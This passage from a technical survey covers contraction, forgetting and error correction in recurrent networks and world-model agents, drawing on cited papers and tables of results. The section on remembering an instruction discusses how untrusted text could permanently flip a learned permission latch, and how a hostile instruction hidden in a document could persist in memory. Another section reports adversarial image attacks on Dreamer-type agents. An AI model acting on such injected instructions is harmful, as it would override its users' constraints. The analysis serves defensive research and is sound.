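| 0.999 | 11,508 |

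The tolerance matters much less than α. At α = 0.9, making it ten times finer adds only 22 steps.

A model that uses only its last k inputs does not need recurrence, because a feed-forward network could compute the same thing. Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training. If the step size at training step n is proportional to 1/n, gradient descent on the full model and on the model truncated to its last k inputs leads to nearly the same predictions, and the k needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

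Long memories are also hard to learn, because contraction shrinks training signals as well as errors. Under the bound in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), less than 0.1% of a training signal remains after traveling back 66 time steps if every Jacobian has norm at most 0.9.

### What the constraint cost in practice

Miller and Hardt trained a tanh network and an LSTM without constraints on each of four tasks, then retrained the best versions with a stability constraint and all other settings the same. For the tanh network, they capped the norm of W below 1 after every training step. For the LSTM, they rescaled the weights to meet a sufficient condition for stability.

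| Task and measure | tanh, free | tanh, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in flight queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, Wikitext-2, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, Penn Treebank, bits (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

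The constraint barely reduced performance on music and flight queries, but on text the LSTM lost much of its advantage over the tanh network. A perplexity of 113.2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 113 equally likely words.

Part of this loss comes from the particular condition. If F is the upper bound on the forget gate, the row sums of the weights from the state to the forget gate must be below (1 − F)², and those of the weights from the state to the new content must be at most (1 − F)/4. With F = 0.9 these limits are 0.01 and 0.025, so in an LSTM that keeps its memory for long, the state can have little influence on what is stored next.

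Miller and Hardt then checked whether the unconstrained LSTMs were stable on real text. They used gradient ascent to search for the pairs of states that moved furthest apart. After about 80 steps for the character model and 100 for the word model, even the worst pairs they found had moved closer together. They conclude that the gap in the table is illusory, because the better models already operated in a stable regime.

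The experiment suggests that the sufficient condition was far too strict. But a pair that is slightly closer after 80 steps can still carry plenty of information, and the search covered only ordinary text, so it might have missed worse pairs. The scores are also averages over predictions that depend mostly on recent words, so a model could lose the ability to use one sentence from 1,000 words earlier with hardly any change in perplexity. Miller and Hardt similarly conclude from the equal scores that either the task does not need long-term memory or the unconstrained model does not have it.

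These were single-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the lemma still applies to a contracting model of any size.

### Definite memory and parity

A definite memory machine is a device whose output depends only on its last r input symbols, for some fixed r. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines* (Hammer and Tiño, 2003) proved that such a machine can approximate any contracting network as closely as desired, on inputs of any length. Conversely, a contracting network can simulate any definite memory machine. Small weights make a network contracting, so a network initialized with small weights starts training with a bias towards recent inputs.

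The restriction benefits learning because, for networks with a fixed contraction rate, one can state in advance how many training examples are enough to keep test error close to training error, whatever the data distribution. Hammer and Tiño note that recurrent networks in general have no such guarantee if their arithmetic is exact and their inputs are arbitrary.

Parity is a simple task that definite memory cannot handle. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the output is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 otherwise. A contracting network cannot compute this, even though a machine with only two states can. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument for a closely related task that also applies to parity.

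The correct output is 0 for a string of T zeros and 1 for a string with a 1 followed by T − 1 zeros. After the first symbol, the two states are a distance d apart, and the remaining inputs are identical, so the final distance is at most Kα^{T−1}d. If the readout has Lipschitz constant L_y, the outputs differ by at most L_y K α^{T−1} d. For a long enough string, this bound is less than 1, so at least one of the outputs is wrong. With α = 0.9, K = d = 1 and L_y = 10, the bound falls below 1 once 22 zeros follow the first symbol.

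The proof assumes that the readout magnifies differences by at most a bounded factor. It also requires strings of unbounded length because, as Paaßen and colleagues point out, a contracting network can in principle handle any finite set of strings.

Without the contraction requirement the limit disappears. The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) credit Marvin Minsky with the 1967 result that a simple recurrent network can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. For parity, even one number is enough. Start at h = 1 and use

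h_{t+1} = (1 − 2u_t) h_t

Each 1 flips the sign of the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. This update preserves both the answer and any error, so an error of 0.1 is still 0.1 after a million steps.

### Noise can have the same effect

Noise can make even a network that does not contract forget earlier inputs. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with Gaussian noise in every unit at every step cannot reliably tell whether a string of arbitrary length began with a 0, whatever the network's size and weights. With finitely many exceptions, whether it accepts a string can depend only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r.

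The proof again uses a contraction argument, this time on probabilities. From any state, the noise has at least a small probability c of moving the network into a common region in a way that does not depend on where it started. The difference between the state distributions of two copies with different histories is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. Eventually the difference is too small to support reliable answers.

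But c may be so small that forgetting would take longer than any practical use of the network. The neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(2h_t + u_t), which has stable points near 0.96 and −0.96, can store one bit in its sign. If the noise inside the tanh has a standard deviation of 0.1, changing the sign in a single step takes a noise value more than 19 standard deviations from zero. Several smaller values in a row are more likely to change it, but such a run is still extremely rare.

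Maass and Orponen showed in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that even tiny noise reduces such networks to the power of finite-state machines. According to Maass and Sontag, the same work showed that the networks can still recognize all regular languages if the noise never exceeds a small enough limit. A network can therefore combine permanent memory with resistance to small errors if the memory is discrete.

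### Several stable regions

A network with several stable regions can store a value by staying in one of them. To prove that such a memory works in the same neuron, suppose that u_t stays between −0.3 and 0.3. If h_t is at least 0.75, the next state is at least tanh(1.2) = 0.83, so the state never leaves the region above 0.75. The slope of the update in that region is at most 0.61, so any two runs there converge with α = 0.61 and K = 1. By symmetry, the same holds below −0.75.

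An injected error therefore fades quickly if it doesn't push the state out of its region, while the stored bit lasts indefinitely. The neuron is a latch that holds its bit under small inputs and changes it under large ones. A single input of −3 moves the state from anywhere into the lower region, and a single input of 3 moves it into the upper one.

Networks can develop such regions during training. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), networks trained with noise in their recurrent neurons formed tight clusters of states. In every case, treating each cluster as a single state produced a finite-state machine that recognised the training language.

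The recurrent layers in current language models cannot do this. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, the layer used in Qwen3.8-27B, have updates that are affine in the state: for a given input, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a vector. Chung and colleagues prove that such a layer cannot both preserve its stored values exactly and correct errors between them. Take an input sequence that should leave every stored value unchanged, such as two 1s in the parity task. Over this sequence the layer applies some matrix A and adds some vector. If it returns the states c_1 and c_2 exactly to themselves, subtracting one equation from the other gives

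A(c_1 − c_2) = c_1 − c_2

An error in the direction from one stored state to the other therefore keeps its full size. A layer that shrinks such errors also shrinks the distance between its stored values, as Mamba's decay does.

A trained layer also adds its own small error at each repetition, and these errors add up. If two stored states are 1 apart and the current state drifts from one toward the other by 0.001 per repetition, it reaches the halfway point after 500 repetitions.

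Chung and colleagues tested this on parity, on counting modulo 6, and on tracking the order of three objects as they change places. They trained on sequences of up to 60 steps and tested on sequences of up to 1,000. The table shows the longest sequence on which the best two-layer version of each model kept at least 90% accuracy:

| Recurrent layer | Parity | Counting modulo 6 | Order of three objects |
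|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Mamba-3 | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Dense network with input-only gates | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All the layers except the tanh network are affine. Parity is the easiest of the three tasks for them, because an error can keep flipping sign indefinitely without causing a wrong two-way choice. The network with input-only gates reached 1,000 steps on the hardest task, so a layer that cannot correct errors may still work for many steps. Each entry is the best of 81 training runs, so the table shows what these layers can achieve rather than their typical performance.

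The type of nonlinearity also matters. When Chung and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, a maximum or a sorting operation, the network still tracked the three objects for 1,000 steps. Normalising the whole state vector instead did not work, because it rescales all directions together.

Error correction slows computation because standard methods compute the states of a tanh network one after another, while an affine layer can process a whole sequence in parallel. This parallel processing is one reason large language models use affine layers. The hybrids that Chung and colleagues suggest would put nonlinear or attention layers between the affine layers.

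### Finite sets and continuous values

The latch restores one of two values. Zhang and Xu (2026) prove in *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* that exact restoration works for a finite set of values but never for a continuum.

If a decoder recovers the stored value after any error of size up to ε, then the balls of radius ε around the states that represent different values cannot overlap, because the decoder would have to give two answers for a point in both. These states are therefore more than 2ε apart. Only finitely many such states fit into any bounded region, so the region cannot store a continuum of values, such as all the numbers between 0 and 1, with this error tolerance.

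The finite limit is large. One entry between −1 and 1 can hold 10 values that remain distinguishable despite errors of up to 0.1, and 16 such entries can hold 10^16 combinations. A system can therefore store a speed limit robustly by rounding it to one of a few hundred levels, although this introduces a rounding error.

Zhang and Xu ran an eight-state machine and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 to the latent state at every step. The rate of wrong states was 0.670 without correction, 0.254 for a recurrent network trained with noise, and 0.187 when they moved the state to the nearest valid one after each step. Errors remained because large noise sometimes pushes the state closer to a wrong state than to the correct one, and the correction makes the mistake permanent.

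A continuous memory requires that only some directions contract. According to Zhang and Xu, removing a difference between two states is safe exactly when the difference cannot change any future prediction. If the state has d dimensions and the predictions depend on k of them, an exact corrector can eliminate at most d − k directions.

They illustrate this with a state of three numbers, where one is a continuous memory and the other two carry only noise. Multiplying all three by 0.78 at each step raised the typical error in the memory from 0.108 to 0.574. Eliminating only the two noise directions left the memory's error at 0.108. This correction could not reduce that error because an error along the memory direction is indistinguishable, within the model, from a different memory.

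Keeping a direction exactly neutral is also hard because small errors compound. Over 1,000 steps, a stored number multiplied by 0.999 at each step loses 63% of its value, and one multiplied by 1.001 grows 2.7-fold. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) argues that standard recurrent networks cannot stay robustly on the boundary between decay and growth.

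Control theory has a weaker form of contraction that leaves room for memory. Ordinary contraction shrinks all lengths. With k-contraction for k = 2, all areas shrink, so errors may grow in one direction if they shrink faster in the others. Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025), in *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, apply this to continuous-time networks that combine a linear system with activations such as tanh. An example is

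dx_1/dt = −x_1 + 2 tanh(x_1)

dx_2/dt = −2x_2

The first variable has stable points near 1.9 and −1.9 and can store a bit, while the second loses its starting value. Near x_1 = 0, errors in x_1 grow at rate 1 and errors in x_2 shrink at rate 2, so areas still shrink. The network is not contracting, but it passes Richardson and colleagues' test for k = 2. Every bounded run of a network that passes this test settles at a resting point, and there may be several. Richardson and colleagues also give a direct parameterisation, so training can search among networks that pass.

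This guarantee covers only networks whose inputs never change. Richardson and colleagues replace changing inputs with trained constants and note that k-contraction does not guarantee stability in systems that vary over time. The guarantee also does not include a bound on the error each resting point can withstand. For a model that receives new input at every step, the proof for the latch is more useful because it gives both the range of inputs and the region of safe states.

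### Remembering an instruction

Suppose an agent reads "never delete a file without asking" at the start of a task and has reason to delete one 10,000 tokens later. If its state contracts with K = 1 and the instruction's trace must keep at least 10% of its original size, α has to be at least 0.99977. At that rate, an injected error can take 3,000 steps to halve, and an error that recurs at every step can build up to more than 4,000 times its size. At α = 0.9, both errors and the instruction fade within a few dozen steps.

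If a constraint is the same in every deployment, training can put it into the weights, where contraction cannot erase it. An instruction that varies between users can be included in the input at every step. Contraction then helps, because after an error the state returns to the trajectory set by the inputs. But the guarantee depends on the system that supplies the instruction, and the instruction must affect the state strongly enough that the other inputs don't outweigh it.

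Another option is to add an external memory to a contracting network, as Paaßen and colleagues do. A trained classifier decides when to save the current state and when to restore a saved one. If the network can distinguish sufficiently long input sequences, the combined system can recognise every regular language. They acknowledge that this system no longer forgets its starting state the way a contracting network must. The memory also restores a corrupted state exactly as it was saved. The attention cache in a hybrid language model has the same strength and weakness.

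Latches work well for instructions that choose from a short list. Twenty yes-or-no permissions need twenty latches, which together have about a million settings. The proof for each latch assumes that ordinary inputs stay below 0.3 in magnitude. In a language model, the earlier layers compute these inputs from text, so a safety argument would also require showing that no untrusted text can produce an input of −3. A small error doesn't change the permission, but a successful attack changes it permanently, and the latch then keeps the wrong value despite further errors.

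Rare constraints make it hard to decide which directions a model can safely forget. Since nobody can test all futures, Zhang and Xu certify a correction against a declared set of tests. If none of the tests involves deleting a file, erasing an instruction about deleting files changes none of the results, and the certificate does not cover the loss. Broader certificates quickly require much more testing. In one of their examples, the number of test outcomes that would be enough exceeds 10 billion when the predictions depend on just four dimensions.

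Short trials can miss the problem too. If a trace decays by 1% per step, 37% of it remains after 100 steps but only 0.004% after 1,000. An agent could therefore follow its instruction in every short test and still fail to follow it in a long task. A memory test has to run for as long as the system will in use, with realistic inputs in between.

Forgetting also limits the damage from a hostile instruction hidden in a document. In a state that contracts at one rate in all directions, such an instruction fades as fast as a legitimate one. A latch or an external memory can preserve either one indefinitely, so the system has to control which sources may write to it.

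## World models: correcting errors with observations and rolling forward without them

An agent that can observe its surroundings again does not have to keep everything in its latent state, because new observations can restore some of what the state has lost and correct errors in it. An agent with a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, has this help only while it acts, when it updates its latent state from observations. To predict where different actions would lead, it runs the same model forward without observations.

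### One latent state, two updates

The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family, whose common design Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, describe. The latent state has a deterministic part h_t and a part z_t that the model draws at random, to represent what it is unsure about. After an action a_t, a recurrent network computes

h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)

When acting, the agent then draws z_{t+1} from a distribution that depends on h_{t+1} and the new camera image. When imagining, it has no image, so it draws z_{t+1} from one that depends on h_{t+1} alone. Training pulls the two distributions towards each other.

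Dreamer uses imagined runs to train an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. After training, the actor picks actions directly from the current latent state, so a faulty rollout affects Dreamer through what the actor learned. TD-MPC2, another widely used agent, also rolls its model forward at every step while acting to compare candidate plans, so faulty rollouts affect each decision directly.

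A stability analysis of either update compares two runs with the same actions and random draws. The runs also share observations when the agent is acting, but imagined runs have none. The two updates have different Jacobians, so showing that one is contracting in a given metric does not show that the other is.

### Why an estimator can converge on an unstable system

Suppose that a quantity grows by 10% per step, x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t, and that a sensor reports o_t, which is x_t plus some noise. An estimator that knows the growth rate can correct its estimate m_t by a fraction k of the discrepancy:

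m_{t+1} = 1.1m_t + k(o_t − m_t)

If two copies of the model start from different estimates of x and receive the same readings, each step multiplies the difference between their estimates by 1.1 − k. With k = 0.6, the difference halves every step, even though x grows without limit. Without readings, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1. After 20 steps, an initial difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.000001 with readings and grows to about 6.7 without them.

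With a noiseless sensor, the true sequence x_t satisfies the estimator's equation, so it is one of the estimator's possible runs. Contraction makes all runs converge to each other, and therefore to the true sequence. Contraction alone would not ensure this, because two runs could converge to the same wrong answer. Control engineers call an estimator with both properties a contracting observer.

Faster correction also lets in more sensor noise, so it isn't always better. If the noise is independent from step to step with standard deviation 1, the typical long-run error is 0.46 for k = 0.2, 0.69 for k = 0.6 and 1.1 for k = 1.1. Setting k = 1.1 removes an old error in a single step, but the estimate then depends only on the latest reading.

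The estimator also needs an accurate model. With k = 0.6, if it assumes that x grows by 5% when x actually grows by 10%, it still contracts, but its error settles at 7.7% of x, so the error grows as x grows.

### What a learned observer needs

In the example, the estimate and the quantity are the same kind of number. A recurrent network's latent state has no such built-in meaning, so a proof has to show that the latent state comes to represent the physical state at all. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* does this for networks of the form dh/dt = κg(h, o), where the gain κ sets how fast the latent state reacts to the observation o. The proof needs several conditions:

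1. For every observation, the latent dynamics contract, so that distances shrink like e^{−κt}.
2. The gain is high enough. It must be more than twice the Lipschitz constant of the equations that govern the physical system, and above a further threshold that the theorem does not put a number on.
3. The physical system is deterministic, receives no control inputs and stays in a bounded region.
4. The observation and its first ℓ time derivatives determine the physical state.
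5. The latent state has at least p(ℓ + 1) entries, where p is the number of sensor channels, and the observations can move it in enough independent directions. Almost any choice of weights meets the condition on directions, and a program can check it after training.

Then each physical state has its own latent state, the network's latent state converges to the one for the current physical state, and a decoder can recover the physical state from it. The physical system doesn't have to be stable and can even be chaotic, provided that it stays bounded.

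With sensor noise, the error at time t is at most

decoder error + cκ^ℓ e^{−κt} × (initial latent error) + 2cκ^ℓ G × (largest noise)

where G limits how strongly g responds to the observation and c is a constant. Raising κ removes the initial error exponentially faster, but it also raises the noise term. If ℓ = 3, doubling κ makes that term eight times as large. The decoder may need to grow too. For one sensor and ℓ = 3, the bound on its number of weights rises at least 4,000-fold when κ doubles. The paper's simulated oscillator has ℓ = 3, and for each decoder size its error fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose again.

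The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The paper therefore also tests a real service robot that estimates its position from wheel and motion sensors, using 27 km of recordings from four buildings. A recurrent network corrects the measured movements, with laser-based positions as training targets. The contracting network beat an ordinary GRU and varied less over five training runs. The ordinary GRU also forgot its starting state in all 20 trials with different starting states, although its training did not require this.

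The experiment differs from the theorem's setting. The robot receives commands, and the networks use κ = 1 without a check that this is high enough. More importantly, contraction applies to the state of the correcting network but not to the position estimate, which is a running total of the corrected movements, so a wrong correction stays in it permanently. If that correction turns the estimated heading by one degree, the position error grows by about 1.7% of the distance the robot then travels.

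### Beliefs that stay close on average

When the environment is random, a program should track a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Exact beliefs are often too large to store, so the program has to simplify them at every step. Boyen and Koller (1998) proved in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* that the expected accumulated error stays bounded, even though each simplification can add new error.

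They measure the error of an approximate belief ψ by its relative entropy to the exact belief φ, which is Σ φ_i ln(φ_i/ψ_i). It is zero when the two beliefs are equal. Each time step changes it in three ways:

1. The system moves at random. Let s be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states. This movement multiplies the relative entropy by at most 1 − s.
2. An observation arrives, and both beliefs take it into account. On average over the observations that the exact belief predicts, this does not increase the relative entropy.
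3. The program simplifies its belief, which adds at most ε.

The expected error is therefore at most ε/s. For a two-state machine that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, the overlap s is 0.2, so simplification errors of ε = 0.01 per step add up to at most 0.05.

The forgetting here comes from the system's own randomness, as in Maass and Sontag's proof about noisy networks. The bound does not account for any correction from observations. For a deterministic system, the overlap is usually zero and the bound is vacuous, however good the sensors are. The observer theorem covers this case, so the two results complement each other.

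A single observation can increase the error in an approximate belief. Suppose the exact belief gives two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the approximate belief gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The relative entropy is 0.14. A sensor that identifies the state correctly 90% of the time then reports the second state. The exact belief moves to 0.5 for each state, but the approximate belief moves only to 0.92 and 0.08, and the relative entropy rises to 0.59. Averaged over both possible reports, the relative entropy falls to 0.12, but an attacker who controls the sensor can send the report that raises it every time.

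Boyen and Koller also assume that the program uses the true probabilities of movements and observations. A learned world model has errors in both, and an incorrect estimate of a sensor's reliability can make updates harmful even on average.

### Attacks that stop halfway

Zhang and colleagues measured how well four Dreamer-type agents perform when their input images are corrupted. They used 20 simulated tasks, ten with a robot arm and ten that involve balancing, reaching or walking. An attacker with full access to the network changed each pixel slightly to achieve one of five goals, such as lowering the critic's value estimates or pushing the latent state away from its clean value. The score, which has a maximum of 1, averages performance over a range of attack strengths starting at zero. On the ten balancing, reaching and walking tasks, R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent, scored 0.82 under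 random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks.

On four of those tasks, they also attacked only some of the images. These are averages over random noise and the five attacks:

| Images attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Every second image | 0.77 | 0.73 |
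| Every fourth image | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The agents scored much higher when the perturbation stopped halfway through the episode than when it continued throughout. These scores include the half under attack, so even an agent that recovered immediately would lose roughly half as much as under a continuous attack. Measured against a nearly clean reference with random noise on every sixth image (a score of about 0.96), R2-Dreamer lost 56% as much as under a continuous attack, and Dreamer-InfoNCE lost 62% as much.

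Attacks on the second half reduced both agents' performance only about 40% as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that the early attack leaves in the recurrent state. Those errors may be part of the reason, but the early attack also leaves the robot in a bad position. A walker that has fallen over needs time to get up even if its latent state is perfect. Giving the agent a fresh latent state when the attack stops would separate the two effects.

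The attacks on every fourth image are better evidence that observations correct errors in the latent state. They corrupted a quarter of the images but caused only 7% to 10% of the damage of a continuous attack, so the three clean images between attacks removed most of the effect. But the attacker optimised one image at a time, and an attacker who planned across several images might do more harm.

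The attack that pushed the latent state as far as possible from its clean value did the most damage in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with 32 for the attack on the critic's estimate. Contraction limits how far a latent state can be from its intended value, but in these agents that distance predicted harm poorly.

### Rolling forward without observations

In an open-loop rollout, no new observation corrects the state, so the error recursion applies in full. Later work on world models usually cites the form of the recursion given by Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. This form allows for random environments by comparing distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the one-step prediction error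 is at most ε in this distance, the recursion's bound still holds, and L can be the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants.

They also bound the error in predicted reward. Agents usually multiply a reward n steps ahead by dⁿ, where the discount factor d is slightly below 1. If the reward changes by at most R per unit of distance, the error in the total for a fixed way of choosing actions is at most

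Rεd / ((1 − d)(1 − dL))

as long as dL is below 1. L can therefore be slightly above 1, because the discount shrinks distant errors faster than they grow. With d = 0.99 the bound is about 900Rε for L = 0.9, 9,900Rε for L = 1 and 19,600Rε for L = 1.005. Above L = 1.0101 there is no bound.

A smaller L isn't always better for the agent. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, describe an experiment in which Asadi and colleagues capped the weight norms of models of two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Policies trained inside these models earned the highest returns in the original simulators when the cap was intermediate.

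The Lipschitz bound can also fail to predict which rollouts will diverge. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) extends the bound to environments made of connected parts, such as tools that call one another. Its L is the largest eigenvalue of the graph of connections multiplied by the norms of the model's weight matrices. For a fully connected graph with 50 nodes, L was 224.9, which would allow an error to grow by a factor of about 10^75 in 32 steps. Yet none of the three runs diverged, and the median error after 32 steps was the lowest of all seven graph types. For graphs with a few highly connected hubs, L was only 24.3, but all three runs diverged.

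The graph factor looks too large, which partly explains this. In Song and Cai's representative model, each message shrinks according to how many connections its nodes have, which brings the graph's largest eigenvalue down to 1. Without the graph factor, L is between 4.1 and 4.7 for all seven types, so it still doesn't predict which ones diverge.

The analysis is more useful for models that predict the connections as well as the nodes. Errors in the nodes then cause errors in the connections, and vice versa. If each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step on its own, but also adds 0.2 of its size to the other kind, the bound on the combined error grows by 10% per step.

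One-step accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy over long rollouts. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tests world models in simple isolated environments, a model called MoSim had relatively low error at first, but its error grew exponentially with rollout length. The error of three other models changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object comes to rest. The real system contracts there, so a model that also brings the object to rest can predict the final state correctly despite earlier errors.

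### Exploding rollouts and layer normalisation

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, ran long rollouts with and without layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed average and spread. Their networks predict the next physical state of a simulated walking or running robot from its current state and action. The networks have no memory, but a rollout feeds each prediction back in as the next state, so the same recursion applies. They tested six sets of trained models on recorded actions from three datasets, with 200 rollouts in each of the 18 settings.

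Without layer normalisation, the 95th percentile of the error exploded in 16 of the 18 settings, and the median error exploded in 12. With it, neither exploded in any setting. In one example without layer normalisation, the predicted states left the normal range after about ten steps. Models trained on a narrower range of behaviour tended to explode sooner.

Ni and colleagues' model predicts the change in the state by multiplying the normalised outputs of its last hidden layer by output weights W. If that layer has k outputs, the normalised vector always has length √k, so one step can move the state by at most √k‖W‖, and H steps by at most H√k‖W‖. For k = 200 and ‖W‖ = 0.1, these limits are about 1.4 for one step and 141 for 100 steps.

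Layer normalisation limits a rollout to at most linear growth, where it might otherwise grow exponentially. This was enough to prevent the explosions, but it is much weaker than contraction because it doesn't make two rollouts approach each other. Normalisation can even magnify small differences, as it does in Mamba blocks.

Ni and colleagues also stop a rollout when their 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere on the training data. This limit cannot catch an error that all the models share. It still allowed rollouts of hundreds of steps, and cutting them shorter to avoid compounding errors can do more harm than the errors. A stricter limit, which cut most rollouts to between one and ten steps, reduced the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. After a short rollout, the agent has to rely on the critic's estimate of all later reward, and that estimate became far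 too high without real experience to correct it.

### Training rollouts to agree with observations

Another approach is to penalise rollout errors during training. Bhand and Joshi tested this in a small study. Their consistency loss compares the model's free-running predictions, up to 20 steps ahead, with the latent states that an encoder computes from the frames that actually followed. To measure stretching, they took pairs of latent states, rolled both forward for 20 steps with the same actions, and divided the final distance by the initial one. The table gives the average over training runs of the value that 95% of pairs stay below:

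| Data | Without the loss | With the loss (weight 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-MNIST, videos of drifting digits | 4.96 | 1.01 |
| Pendulum | 2.51 | 1.74 |
| CartPole | 2.96 | 3.17 |

On Moving-MNIST, the loss also halved the prediction error at 20 steps. Four of the six training runs at this weight ended with a value below 1. None of the three runs at either neighbouring weight did, so those four results may be due to chance. The large drop from 4.96 is not due to chance, and a weight of 0.2 already brought the value down to 1.04.

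A value below 1 would still not show contraction. The measure ignores the worst 5% of pairs, and it is a poor test of how small errors evolve because randomly chosen latent states tend to be far apart. It did cast doubt on one design, AntisymmetricRNN, which stretched distances by a factor of 5.22 even with the consistency loss. Kozachkov and colleagues also found an error in that design's original stability argument.

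On Pendulum and CartPole, the value never fell below 1 at any weight. Bhand and Joshi suggest that actions behave like noise in the latent dynamics, since adding noise to the Moving-MNIST model during training increased its stretching roughly in proportion. Their fitted line predicts 2.2 for Pendulum and 3.1 for CartPole, and it matches the CartPole result much better. A simpler reason to expect values above 1 is that an upright pendulum is unstable. In the standard simulator, a small tilt grows almost 50-fold in 20 steps. A model that shrank all differences would fail to reproduce this growth, which is the part of the task that matters most.

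The loss did not help planning either. On Pendulum, a planner tried 32 random sequences of ten actions in the learned model at each step and used the best. The average return, where higher is better, was −713 without the loss, −756 with a weight of 0.8 and −768 with a weight of 1.2. The difference could be chance, since each setting had only three training runs and the runs without the loss had a spread of 62. The model's prediction error on Pendulum was also already tiny, so the loss had little to improve. The result shows that less stretching need not lead to better plans, but not whether a contracting model would plan better, because none of these models was contracting.

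A consistency loss can help when it targets the errors the agent will meet. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. These changes affect every frame, so new observations cause the error instead of correcting it, and each planning rollout starts from a wrong latent state. Park and colleagues altered half of the starting images in each training batch and required the rollouts from them to match the encodings of nearly unaltered later frames. A second loss kept the encoder steady. Across six control tasks, the average return was 778, compared with 599 for plain TD-MPC2. The altered images probably account for some of this gain, but altering every image in the same way, without the split, gave only 48% of the full method's performance.

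Errors can also compound in latent space when a model feeds its predictions back in. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that errors inevitably accumulate in quadrotor models that feed predicted physical states back in, and they predict latent states instead. Their model still feeds each predicted latent state back in, but it may help that they train on the error over the whole rollout and leave out sensor details that the controller doesn't need. They report accurate long predictions and successful outdoor flights.

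A rollout avoids recursion only if no prediction becomes an input to a later one. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) compares recursive and non-recursive methods for language models that predict how a situation described in text will develop. A made-up fact inserted into the latent state persisted through recursive rollouts. Its effect faded in a model that reasons through intermediate steps without feeding a predicted state back in, and with the same data and training, that model was also more accurate over long horizons. When a rollout has to be recursive, periodically returning to observed evidence limits the errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several partial remedies and concludes that none eliminates compounding errors.

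## Feedback between a learned policy and its environment

A policy, the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions, affects its own future inputs, so an error in its latent state can return to it through the environment. The error can grow around this loop even if the policy and the environment each contract on their own, as with two connected neurons.

Let x be the state of a policy and y the state of its environment:

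x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + 0.8y_t

y_{t+1} = 0.5y_t + 0.8x_t

An error in x halves at every step for any fixed sequence of y values, and the same holds for y given any fixed sequence of x values. When x and y feed back into each other, however, x + y grows by a factor of 1.3 per step, so an error of 0.001 in both states exceeds 1 after 27 steps.

### The small-gain condition

A standard test for such loops is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. Let γ_1 be the incremental gain from y to x and γ_2 the gain from x to y. If an outside error of total size D enters x, the errors satisfy E_x ≤ γ_1 E_y + D and E_y ≤ γ_2 E_x. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

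E_x ≤ D/(1 − γ_1γ_2)

as long as γ_1γ_2 is below 1. An error that travels once round the loop then comes back smaller.

In the example, a lasting change of 1 in y changes x by 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6. The product of the two gains is 2.56, so the loop fails the test, as it should. But the test ignores signs. If the 0.8 in the second equation becomes −0.8, errors in the loop shrink by about 6% per step, yet the loop still fails the test because the product is still 2.56.

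The condition can also be very restrictive. If the environment has a gain of 5, the policy's gain must stay below 0.2, which may be too low for it to be useful. An unstable environment has no finite gain, so no policy can satisfy the condition, even one that would stabilise the environment. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes small-gain certificates for a network added to an existing controller as generally conservative.

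### Joining a controller to an observer

An agent that cannot see the full state of its environment has to act on an estimate. Suppose again that a quantity x grows by 10% per step and that an observer estimates it as m, but now a controller uses m to push against the growth:

x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t − 0.6m_t

m_{t+1} = 1.1m_t − 0.6m_t + 0.6(x_t − m_t)

The estimation error m − x still halves at every step, as it did without the controller. The first equation is equivalent to x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t − 0.6(m_t − x_t). The estimation error therefore affects x, but x does not affect it, so the two do not form a feedback loop.

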